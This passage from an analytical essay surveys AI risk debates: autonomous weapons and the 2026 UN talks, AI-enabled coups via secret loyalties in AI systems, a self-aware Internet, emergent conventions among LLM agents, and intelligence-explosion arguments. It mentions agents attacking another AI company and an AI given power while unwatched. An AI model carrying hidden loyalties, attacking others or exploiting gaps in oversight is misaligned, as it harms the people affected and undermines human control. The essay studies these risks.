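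Lin and colleagues proposed that, after long and realistic testing, it would be acceptable to deploy robots whose mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's. They also acknowledged a "first-generation problem", which is that nobody will know what kinds of mistake such robots make until the robots have made them. Testing cannot reproduce every battlefield or every path through millions of lines of code.

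An average also hides the fact that soldiers misjudge situations in different ways, while a thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake on the same day. A fleet could match the typical soldier in tests and still cause a massacre that no group of soldiers would, if the one situation it misreads came up everywhere at once. The standard would be much safer if it also limited the worst plausible failure.

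In *Killer robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected on different grounds, asking who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally count as a war crime. He argued that the programmers could not have foreseen what the machine would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense, so it would be wrong to send such weapons to war. Lin and colleagues replied that an army could simply declare the commanding officer responsible. This would settle whom to punish without settling whether the punishment was fair, and Lin and colleagues conceded that it may be too simple when poor testing or a faulty design caused the harm.

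The two camps disagreed more about what to do next than about the robots of 2008. Arkin knew that no existing machine could do what he described, and wanted to build one. Sharkey doubted that anyone could for decades, and feared that armed forces would use such research to justify going ahead. The Navy report listed this among the risks. It also noted that the Pentagon's main plan for unmanned systems, which ran to 2032, never used the word "ethics". Sharkey's 50 years have not passed, and machines have become far better at recognising objects since 2008. But lawful targeting also requires judging intention, for example whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or somebody trying to surrender.

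### People who use robots against other people

Hugo de Garis, an artificial-brain researcher who spoke at the AGI-08 workshop, expected a war between humans over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people. In his book *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts that "Cosmists" will regard building them as humanity's destiny, while "Terrans" will regard it as an intolerable risk to the species. He argues that the Terrans will have to strike before the machines exist, because afterwards it will be too late. De Garis thought the war would come in the second half of this century and kill billions.

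The logic of striking early is sound, but the assumption that a disagreement would produce two armies is weak. Nuclear power, cloning and genetically modified food all divided people deeply, but led to protests and laws rather than world wars. States own most of the weapons, and both camps would have supporters in every state. In a more believable version, one government would attack another's laboratories because it feared falling behind. This would require rivalry between states but no new ideology.

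Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, saw a danger even if people never lost control of machines. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard 2010) was partly a reply to the AAAI panel's advice to reassure the public. Hibbard agreed that intelligent machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans". He listed "unassailable robot armies supporting dictators" among the results and called for regulations and treaties.

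Hibbard did not spell out the mechanism, but the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 illustrates it. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, and soldiers sometimes refuse. The coup collapsed after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament. Robots would not refuse unless somebody had designed them to. They would not have to be unassailable, because a ruler who only wants to stay in power needs a force stronger than his own citizens, not one that could defeat a foreign army.

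Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked this idea out in much more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025), which Davidson discussed at length on a podcast (AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). Anyone who wanted to seize a state has always needed many others to cooperate, from soldiers to civil servants. AI that could do their work would remove that check. The authors describe three conditions that would make a coup easier:

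- Leaders replace staff, who may refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Somebody inside an AI company builds a secret loyalty into its systems, which then spread through the army and the government before anyone notices.
- A small group has exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Their remedies follow from these conditions. Companies should train their systems to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties. Governments should require military AI to obey the law and should not let one person command all of it.

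The analysis is a warning about future systems that could replace much of an army or a civil service, not a description of those that existed in 2025. A robot force would need mechanics and suppliers, who could go on strike. That made a robot revolt look impractical, but it is a weaker objection here because a ruler can pay or threaten a few thousand mechanics much more easily than command the loyalty of a whole army. A better objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. That helps only if access to the best systems is widely shared, which is why the analysis puts so much emphasis on exclusive access.

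A comment under the online post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a successful coup would be a sign that AI does what its users want, since the machines would have seized a country and then handed it over. But the plotters would have to trust the AI with power when they were least able to have people watch it, which would give a machine with aims of its own an ideal opportunity. A human attempt to seize power could therefore become the takeover that Warwick feared, without the robots having to organise the revolt themselves.

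A coup carried out with obedient robots is not a machine takeover, because the person in charge can still switch them off. For everyone else, it is little different from a loss of control, because they cannot. Sceptics in 2008 had less reason to dismiss this scenario than the other two, because it requires no malfunction and no motives on the machines' part, and people have seized power by force throughout history.

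### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Sharkey's prediction that these weapons would arrive piecemeal has held up well. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used armed drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The experts did not establish that any had killed someone while operating alone. By November 2026 campaigners were saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts but not widely, according to an Associated Press story (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) names Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East as the places causing most alarm. The campaigners' statement that use is still limited is fairly credible, because they have good reason to stress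 how far the weapons have spread.

Firm evidence about individual attacks is rare. According to a news report, public information does not always reveal how much people were involved. The same drone may be able to fly with or without a human pilot, and its wreckage will not necessarily show whether a person was flying it.

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to them. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. National policies allow the weapons within those limits. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review many new systems. It does not ban the weapons, and "appropriate" could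 mean that a person decides on each target or only decides to switch the weapon on.

Diplomats have discussed the matter for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible new instrument, including a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version omits references to ethics and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable or explainable. Those last omissions matter because the Navy report had identified unpredictability as a major worry in 2008.

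The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. Support was broad, and even Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones are widely used, favoured or was willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

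Early on 21 November the conference settled for two more years of work. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are reasonable, because states have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument but have not promised to make it binding, and armies can go on deploying the weapons in the meantime.

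Even a strong agreement would not fully cover Hibbard's dictator. The September text narrowed the scope from international law to the laws of war, and the convention does not apply to riots and similar unrest within a country. A government that used armed robots against its own protesters could therefore fall outside the new rules.

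## An Internet that becomes self-aware

In this scenario, a mind would arise from the world's connected computers, without anyone building it, once there were enough machines and enough links between them. The idea is older than the Internet. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a blog post, traces it to "Dial F for Frankenstein", a 1960s story by Arthur C. Clarke about an ever more connected telephone network. The best-known version is Skynet, the network of American defence computers in the *Terminator* films, which becomes self-aware and starts a war to exterminate people.

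"Self-aware" covers several properties here. A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. It is self-aware in a narrower sense if it keeps a description of itself and uses it, as a phone does, very crudely, when it reports its own battery level. It has goals if it acts to bring about particular results. A system could have any of these properties without the others, although films merge them into one moment of awakening.

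### Links and synapses

One argument for the idea was based on the Internet's size. Sejnowski (2006), in *When will the Internet become aware of itself?*, estimated that the neurons of the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, could together send at most about a terabit (a million million bits) per second, roughly the capacity of the Internet's main lines at the time. The cortex also has about 100 million million synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, they could store about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, which was also close to his estimate of all the data on the Internet. He expected the Internet to pass the brain on both measures by 2015.

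Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012) reports a similar, later calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Several billion computers with hundreds of millions of transistors each together contain about 10<sup>18</sup> transistors, a thousand times the number of synapses in a brain. Koch argued that a single nerve cell feels nothing, yet 100 billion of them together feel pain and see blue, so a network of computers might also feel something even though no single computer does.

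These calculations show at most that the Internet has enough hardware for self-awareness. It passed Sejnowski's thresholds long ago without any sign of becoming self-aware. Sejnowski allowed for this, remarking that, for all anyone knows, the Internet is already aware of itself. But if an aware Internet would look exactly like an unaware one, its size is no evidence either way. A transistor is also a poor match for a synapse, because it is only a switch, while a synapse changes strength as the brain learns.

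### People and machines as one brain

In 1996 Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, and Ben Goertzel founded a group to study the "global brain", their name for the network that all the people on the planet form with their computers and communication links. They saw people as parts of this brain rather than its rivals. Heylighen hoped for it, as the title *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (Heylighen, 2002) shows.

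He and a colleague, Johan Bollen, also proposed a way to make the web learn. In the brain, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire in close succession. Under their proposal, if one person visits two pages within a short time, the link between the pages grows stronger, or a new link appears, and links that few people follow eventually vanish. A program could then start from pages a person likes and follow the strongest links to find related ones, even if those contain none of the person's search terms. The web would get better at answering questions without anyone planning the links. Online shops were already recommending books in a similar way. This is a believable account of collective intelligence, but it doesn't require the web to have experiences or purposes.

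Both men appeared in *Unknown internet 2* (Brooks, 2009), a short New Scientist article that brought the idea to a wide audience. Brooks asked whether the net could become self-aware and answered yes, "if we play our cards right". Goertzel told the magazine that the Internet behaved "a fair bit like a mind" and might already have a degree of consciousness. The claim about consciousness was weaker than it sounds, because he believed that everything has some consciousness. He did not expect a humanlike mind to arise from the net by itself, and thought somebody would have to build an AI system to serve as its centre.

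Heylighen's claim was also modest because he defined consciousness as a set of mechanisms that control which processes in a brain get the most resources. An Internet with such mechanisms might detect gaps in its own knowledge and fill them. He thought this could happen within a decade if people put as much effort into it as they had put into social networks, though at first we would probably notice little difference. Many programs already monitor and adjust themselves, so by this definition a self-aware Internet is an engineering project. The definition leaves open whether such a network would feel anything.

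Heylighen also addressed the fear of losing control in *The Global Brain FAQ*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, which compares the global brain to a market. Nobody commands it and it may have effects that nobody wants, but its goals come from its users, and it would cease to exist if they stopped using it. But the same page predicts that people who stay out will fall behind and have to join. Even if everyone could stop the system by leaving together, the disadvantage of leaving alone makes it much harder to stop than Heylighen suggests. This danger comes from people's dependence on the network, and would be the same whether or not the network could think.

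### Why most researchers rejected it

The AAAI panel discounted a self-aware Internet without publishing its reasons, but according to *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), its members agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. They evidently doubted that it would arrive by accident, and other scientists explained why that is unlikely.

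The brain shows that size is not enough for consciousness. Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, point out that the cerebellum, a small structure at the base of the brain, has more neurons than any other part, yet widespread damage to it leaves consciousness intact. At the start of deep sleep, consciousness fades although neurons in the cortex keep firing about as much as in quiet wakefulness. Consciousness must therefore depend on how the parts work together. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Slate that the Internet was the right kind of stuff to support a mind, but that brains have a detailed organisation that serves specific purposes. A network that engineers designed for other purposes was extremely unlikely to have the same organisation. Hillis (2009), in *A Forebrain for the World Mind*, found little evidence of the profound thoughts one might expect from a network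 of so many transistors and human minds.

Like a robot, the Internet lacks the evolutionary history that gave animals their wants. The physicist Sean Carroll saw nothing comparable to natural selection that would lead the Internet to become conscious. Even Koch, who thought it might already feel like something to be the Internet, said that it might have none of our survival instincts and that he was not worried about it.

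Selection acts on parts of the network, but it does not make the network as a whole tend to protect itself. Engineers keep the software that works, companies keep whatever makes money, and computer worms that are better at copying themselves last longer. Each part is selected for its own success, and the parts often work against each other, as worms and antivirus programs do. Worms are the most worrying case, and they are dangerous even though they have no mind.

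The most important objection is that a machine can be dangerous without being aware, though many people assumed otherwise. In Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness* (2010), the game designer Will Wright described a sequence in which a machine becomes self-aware, then improves itself, then produces better machines without human help. The first step is the weak one, because a program can improve itself whether or not it feels anything. It needs a description of its own design and a way to test changes, and it can have both as ordinary files.

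Consciousness and ability also do not always occur together in people and existing machines. Koch and Tononi mention patients who are almost completely paralyzed but as conscious as anyone else, and they note that Deep Blue, despite its skill at chess, showed no evidence of consciousness. *Proust among the Machines* (2019), a later essay by Koch, treats a machine's intelligence and whether it feels anything as separate matters. A program that controlled a power grid could do enormous harm without feeling anything, and a network that felt pain would be a moral problem but no threat if it could not act.

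Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, accepted this point while defending a version of the idea. His 2008 essay *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* proposed that the world's connected computers were becoming a superorganism in four stages, which he called manufactured, autonomous, smart and conscious. He thought they were entering the smart stage, roughly at the level of a clever animal that gathers energy and resists attack, and he predicted that they would become harder to turn off. That prediction has been largely right, since hospitals, banks and governments can now hardly work without the network. But Kelly's examples of animal-like behaviour were companies such as Google building power plants and attracting investors. The decisions of the people who run those companies explain this behaviour without a superorganism.

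### What one theory would require

Koch and Tononi thought that people would eventually create a conscious machine, though perhaps not in the way popular accounts imagined. According to their integrated information theory, consciousness requires a single system that can be in a very large number of different states. They argued that it does not require emotion, memory, language, attention or contact with the outside world, since people can lack any one of these and still be conscious.

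They explain the theory with a screen that is either light or dark. A photodiode, a simple light sensor, has two states, so it gains one bit of information when the screen goes dark. A person who sees the dark screen gains far more, because they also rule out red, blue, the Statue of Liberty and everything else the screen might have shown. But having many states is not enough for consciousness. A digital camera with a million such sensors can record 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> different patterns and is obviously not conscious. They argue that this is because each sensor works independently. Cutting the camera's chip in half would not change what either half does, whereas cutting the connections within the conscious parts of a brain would be disastrous.

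The theory expresses this as a quantity, Φ (the Greek letter phi), measured in bits. Roughly, Φ is the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Calculating it requires finding the weakest place to divide the system, because a system that can be divided easily at even one point is not really one thing. That search quickly becomes impossible as systems grow, because a system of *n* parts can be split in two in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 ways. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, so there are about 4 × 10<sup>90</sup> ways to divide its nervous system, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for the worm by this method, let alone for the Internet.

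The camera example nevertheless suggests that the Internet would score poorly. Most of its computers carry on much as before if they lose touch with most of the others, and engineers designed the network to keep working when parts of it fail. This design is nearly the opposite of what the theory requires. The conclusion is not firm even for a supporter of the theory, since Koch later remarked that the Internet might already feel something.

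Because nobody could measure Φ directly in a machine, Koch and Tononi proposed a practical test, in which the machine has to explain what is happening in any picture it is shown. Given a scene from the film *Repo Man*, for example, it should recognise a robbery in a liquor store and understand that one man has raised his hands because the other is pointing a gun at him. No program came close in 2008. AI systems now describe many such pictures well, but this has not settled whether they are conscious. Koch and Tononi later argued that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even if it perfectly simulated a human brain, because consciousness depends on the machine's physical wiring. On that view, a computer could pass their test without being conscious.

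The theory is also much disputed. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, argued that a large but simple network of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while only checking data for errors. Tononi accepted that a simple grid could be conscious, which most critics regarded as a reason to reject the theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* also lists the philosopher John Searle's objection that information exists only for someone who interprets it, and so cannot explain why there is anyone to interpret it. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, though others in the field thought that went too far. The theory is useful here mainly because it shows that a serious account of consciousness might require much more of a system than size.

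### Groups of AI agents

In 2009 the Internet mostly carried messages between people. It now also carries messages between AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps, use other software and write to each other in ordinary language. This removes one of the old objections, because people give these programs goals. It also lets researchers test whether a group of machines can develop behaviour that nobody planned.

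Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran such a test with groups of 24 to 200 agents, using four different language models. In each game, two agents picked at random had to choose a name from the same list. They received a reward if their choices matched and a penalty if they did not, and each then saw the other's choice. An agent could remember only a few of its recent games, and the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a larger group. With ten names on the list, two agents choosing at random would agree in only about one game in ten. Yet after repeated games, the whole group settled on one name, although it had no leader and no agent could see what the group as a whole was doing.

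Groups also tended to settle on some names more often than others, even where a single agent with no memory of earlier games showed no preference. A small minority of agents that kept using a different name could get all the others to adopt it, once the minority was large enough. A company that tests the safety of its agents one at a time could therefore miss behaviour that appears only when many of them interact. The experiment has clear limits, because the game rewarded agreement, which makes agreement unsurprising, and choosing a name from a list is far simpler than the work agents are normally given. Agents have since coordinated in much less artificial conditions, most seriously when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

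None of this coordination is evidence of awareness. For the whole group to agree in the naming game, each agent only had to favour names that had worked recently. Ants find short routes to food and markets set prices in much the same way, and few people conclude that a market feels anything. An agent's own statements are no better evidence. Language models learn from human writing, which includes people's descriptions of their feelings and many stories about machines that become conscious. An agent that tells another it has become conscious may therefore be repeating what it learned from those stories, and so may an agent that agrees.

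## Machines that design better machines

A program can redesign itself without awareness if it is skilled at design. Some researchers thought that once machines were skilled enough, each improvement in their design ability would help them make the next. The AAAI panel was sceptical, although one of its members, McAllester, expected this to happen.

### Good's argument and a nuclear reactor

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), usually dated to 1965, opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers in turn, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion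 that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers who quote the passage often omit that condition, the part that bears on loss of control.

Good's argument has two gaps. He compared the machine with individual people, but designing a computer takes many people. A machine better than any single engineer might still do worse than the industry that built it, which has thousands of specialists and decades of accumulated techniques. In that case, the machine could not build a better successor unaided, though many copies working together might. Good also gave no reason to think that successive improvements would stay large. If each were smaller than the last, they could continue forever and still add up to very little.

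Yudkowsky (2007) tried to show how small the difference might be between self-improvement that fizzles out and self-improvement that runs away. His chapter, drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compared self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The outcome depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is 0.9994, one split leads on average to about 1,700 in all before the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of about 1.0006, at which the number of splits doubles roughly every 1,150 generations of neutrons unless someone intervenes.

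Yudkowsky compared an AI's improvements to the splitting of atoms in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement enables slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, progress slows to a stop, and if it enables slightly more than one, progress accelerates. Fermi's team built its pile steadily, one layer of bricks at a time, and steady work on AI can likewise lead to a sudden change in how the AI behaves. The comparison is also a reply to people who were reassured by the slow pace of AI research, because slow research can produce a fast process. Physicists needed years to build a pile in which each generation of neutrons lasted a tiny fraction of a second.

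But uranium atoms are all equally easy to split, while some software improvements are harder than others. Engineers usually make the easy ones first, so *k* would tend to fall as an AI improved itself. Fermi could also measure how close his pile was to the threshold, but nobody knew how to do this for a computer program. The comparison makes a threshold believable, but it doesn't show that AI has one or that an AI would stay above it for long.

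### Chalmers's numbered premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to write a long paper, published in 2010, whose title, *The Singularity*, is also that of Fortnow's blog post. Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he placed as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

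1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

Chalmers concluded from these premises that there will be superintelligence before too long. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", and he counted disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, and deliberate prevention as defeaters. He set the timing loosely, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. In an article published by IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++ in a talk on the argument, but the published paper defines all three.

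Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, he relied on what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Programming and machine learning probably qualify. Ordinary reproduction does not, because improving how people conceive does not make their children more intelligent. Copying a brain does not qualify either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original.

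The third premise is Good's argument, and Chalmers identified the assumption that supports it. He called this the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. If a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement is only about 21%, too little to produce superintelligence even though the machines never stop improving.

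Chalmers gave little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His example was that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design skill are not the same thing. Both objections are sound. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on *The Singularity*, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he had suggested as the most promising point to attack.

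A common objection is that intelligence is not a single thing that can be measured, let alone compared between people and machines. This objection is weaker than others because Chalmers showed that the argument does not depend on the word "intelligence". The argument needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. This version also shows that an intelligence explosion need not improve every ability. Scientific skill might rise with programming skill while wisdom stayed the same.

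Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but considered it more likely than not by 2100.

### Why returns to ability decide the outcome

A simple equation shows what separates these cases:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*<sup>*r*</sup>

*I* is the ability of the best machine, and the left-hand side is how fast that ability grows. The constant *c* sets the initial speed. The exponent *r* is the returns to ability, or how much faster a more able machine makes further progress. If ability rises by 10%, the speed of progress rises by about 5% when *r* is 0.5, by 10% when *r* is 1, and by 21% when *r* is 2. Every case in the table starts at an ability of 1, with *c* at 0.1 a year.

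| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 20 years | 4.00 | 7.39 | No meaning |

The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. No real quantity becomes infinite, and shortages of electricity, chips or time for experiments would interrupt the growth well before year ten. The world's population had been growing in much the same way as the right-hand column when a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad uses the example to warn against extending a curve merely because it has fitted so far. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

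Returns above 1 do not guarantee a quick explosion either. With the same *c* and an *r* of 1.1, ability becomes infinite only after 100 years. If *r* is below 1, machines still far surpass people eventually, but slowly enough for people to notice and respond, which is the practical difference between the columns for someone worried about control.

The table also shows why the dispute is hard to settle by observation. After five years, the three cases stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 2.00. Machine ability is hard to measure precisely, so an observer could easily mistake one case for another, and by the time the right-hand column is unmistakable, about a year is left.

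An *r* of 2 matches an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose machines design computer chips and need two years of their own working time to double chip speed. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run on the new chips and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole endless series takes four years. *The Singularity* calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a machine could think faster without thinking better. Yudkowsky used the argument in a 1996 article to predict a Singularity by 2021. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing its reliance on hardware trends.

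### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated these ideas with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" stands for the sound of something taking off very fast. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost without precedent, and that somebody should already be working on how to make it friendly to people.

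Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely it was that a single program would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Such an event is unlikely even at 10%, but a 10% risk calls for much more effort than a 1% risk.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should find it more believable when the tools are AI programs. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and assembled a team to do it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and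 email to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood where computing was heading decades before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

Hanson argued that a few great insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users that no single team can replace. He listed features that let one competitor leave the rest behind, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices. Information leaks make such a lead less likely, because rivals copy whatever succeeds. This is partly why farming and industry spread, whereas the first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival.

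Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped people work but left out the most important part, which was making their brains better at inventing tools. Every improvement therefore still depended on the same human minds. He called the missing property recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of what it works with, and argued that an AI that rewrote its own reasoning would have far more of it. Hanson said he was not sure he understood the term, and he did not see why AIs would build on their own successes more than human teams with tools do.

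Yudkowsky cited the origin of life as a precedent. For billions of years nothing in the universe copied itself. Then some molecule did, with occasional errors, and the copies that were better at copying themselves became more common. No one who studied only the earlier universe could have predicted a squirrel by extending a trend. Hanson accepted almost all of this history but doubted the lesson, because he trusted concepts that economists had tested on many cases more than concepts Yudkowsky had largely worked out for himself. Yudkowsky thought past trends were a poor guide to anything with a new structure. The origin of life cannot settle this reasonable disagreement about method, because the first replicator had no competitors, while a new AI would have thousands of rival programs and billions of people around it.

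### Hanson's calculation from past growth

Hanson expected growth so fast that most economists would find it absurd, and he set out his reasons in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* a few months before the debate. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. In the farming era it doubled about every 900 years, and before that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years. Each change of era therefore sped growth up by a factor of between 60 and 250. If another change follows the same pattern, the doubling time will fall from 15 years to between about three weeks and three months. The article gives a range of "a week to a month", which does not follow from its own figures. Growth at either rate would transform the world in a few years.

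Hanson thought that only machines able to replace human labour could make the economy take off. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge advance in one of them would not change the total much. Human labour, however, earns about two-thirds of all income, and machines that could replace it would remove the one shortage that has lasted throughout history. He expected the first such machines to be detailed copies of human brains. The first copy might cost billions of dollars, and the millionth thousands or less. The economy could take off even if the copies never became any cleverer, because businesses could make new workers far faster than parents can raise them.

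The calculation rests on only two earlier transitions, and nobody measured output during the older eras or the first transition. It draws on Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted three periods of steady growth to a series that uses estimates of prehistoric population. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* called a new jump of the same size "a bit hard to swallow". Hanson wrote that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the ones we have. That seems about right, as long as readers take the result only as a rough indication that large jumps have happened before.

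The debate was about whether one project would keep the gains or they would spread, though it is often remembered as a dispute over speed. Hanson's answer, that they would spread, is less reassuring than it first appears. In his scenario, owners of businesses and land grow enormously rich, most people can no longer live on their wages, and fast machine minds in positions of authority leave slower human committees and regulators with little influence. People could lose the ability to correct an economy that doubles every month or two, even if no single machine ever got ahead of the others.

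### Objections from Hall and Thorstad

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote about nanotechnology and AI, came to a more relaxed conclusion. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, started from the belief that a learning program could improve itself without limit, which many researchers had come to doubt after fifty years of failure and called the bootstrap fallacy. The best-known attempts were AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat that made promising discoveries at first and then stalled. There was also a theoretical reason for doubt, which was that a program that learns quickly does so by making strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions stop it from learning anything that does not fit them.

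Hall did not think these failures proved the goal impossible. A chimpanzee will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and a single scientist may get stuck in old habits of thought, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit, because when one scientist's assumptions are wrong, another's may be right. Anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can therefore build a community of them that works as science does. But the same reasoning made him expect a slower take-off, because machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists, and there would have to be many of them. He added that only the ten or so largest supercomputers of the time could have run a human-level AI, and that the first such machines would do the work of secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

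The need for a community is an obstacle for the first machine, but it may not last long. Software is easy to copy, which Hanson's forecast depends on, so going from one artificial scientist to ten thousand could mainly require buying more computers. Hall's forecast about jobs has turned out almost exactly wrong, because programming is among the first kinds of skilled work that AI systems have learned to do well. It is also the kind most useful for building more AI. The forecast was reasonable in 2007, when he could describe automatic programming as one of the least developed parts of AI.

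Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that they would then improve explosively. The first of his five reasons is that a long period of accelerating growth would be extraordinary, so its advocates must provide extraordinary evidence. This is a fair demand of anyone who calls an explosion likely, but it has less force against someone who thinks the chance is one in ten and wants precautions.

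His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research (after inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but the productivity of the research behind that growth fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad points out that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the researcher.

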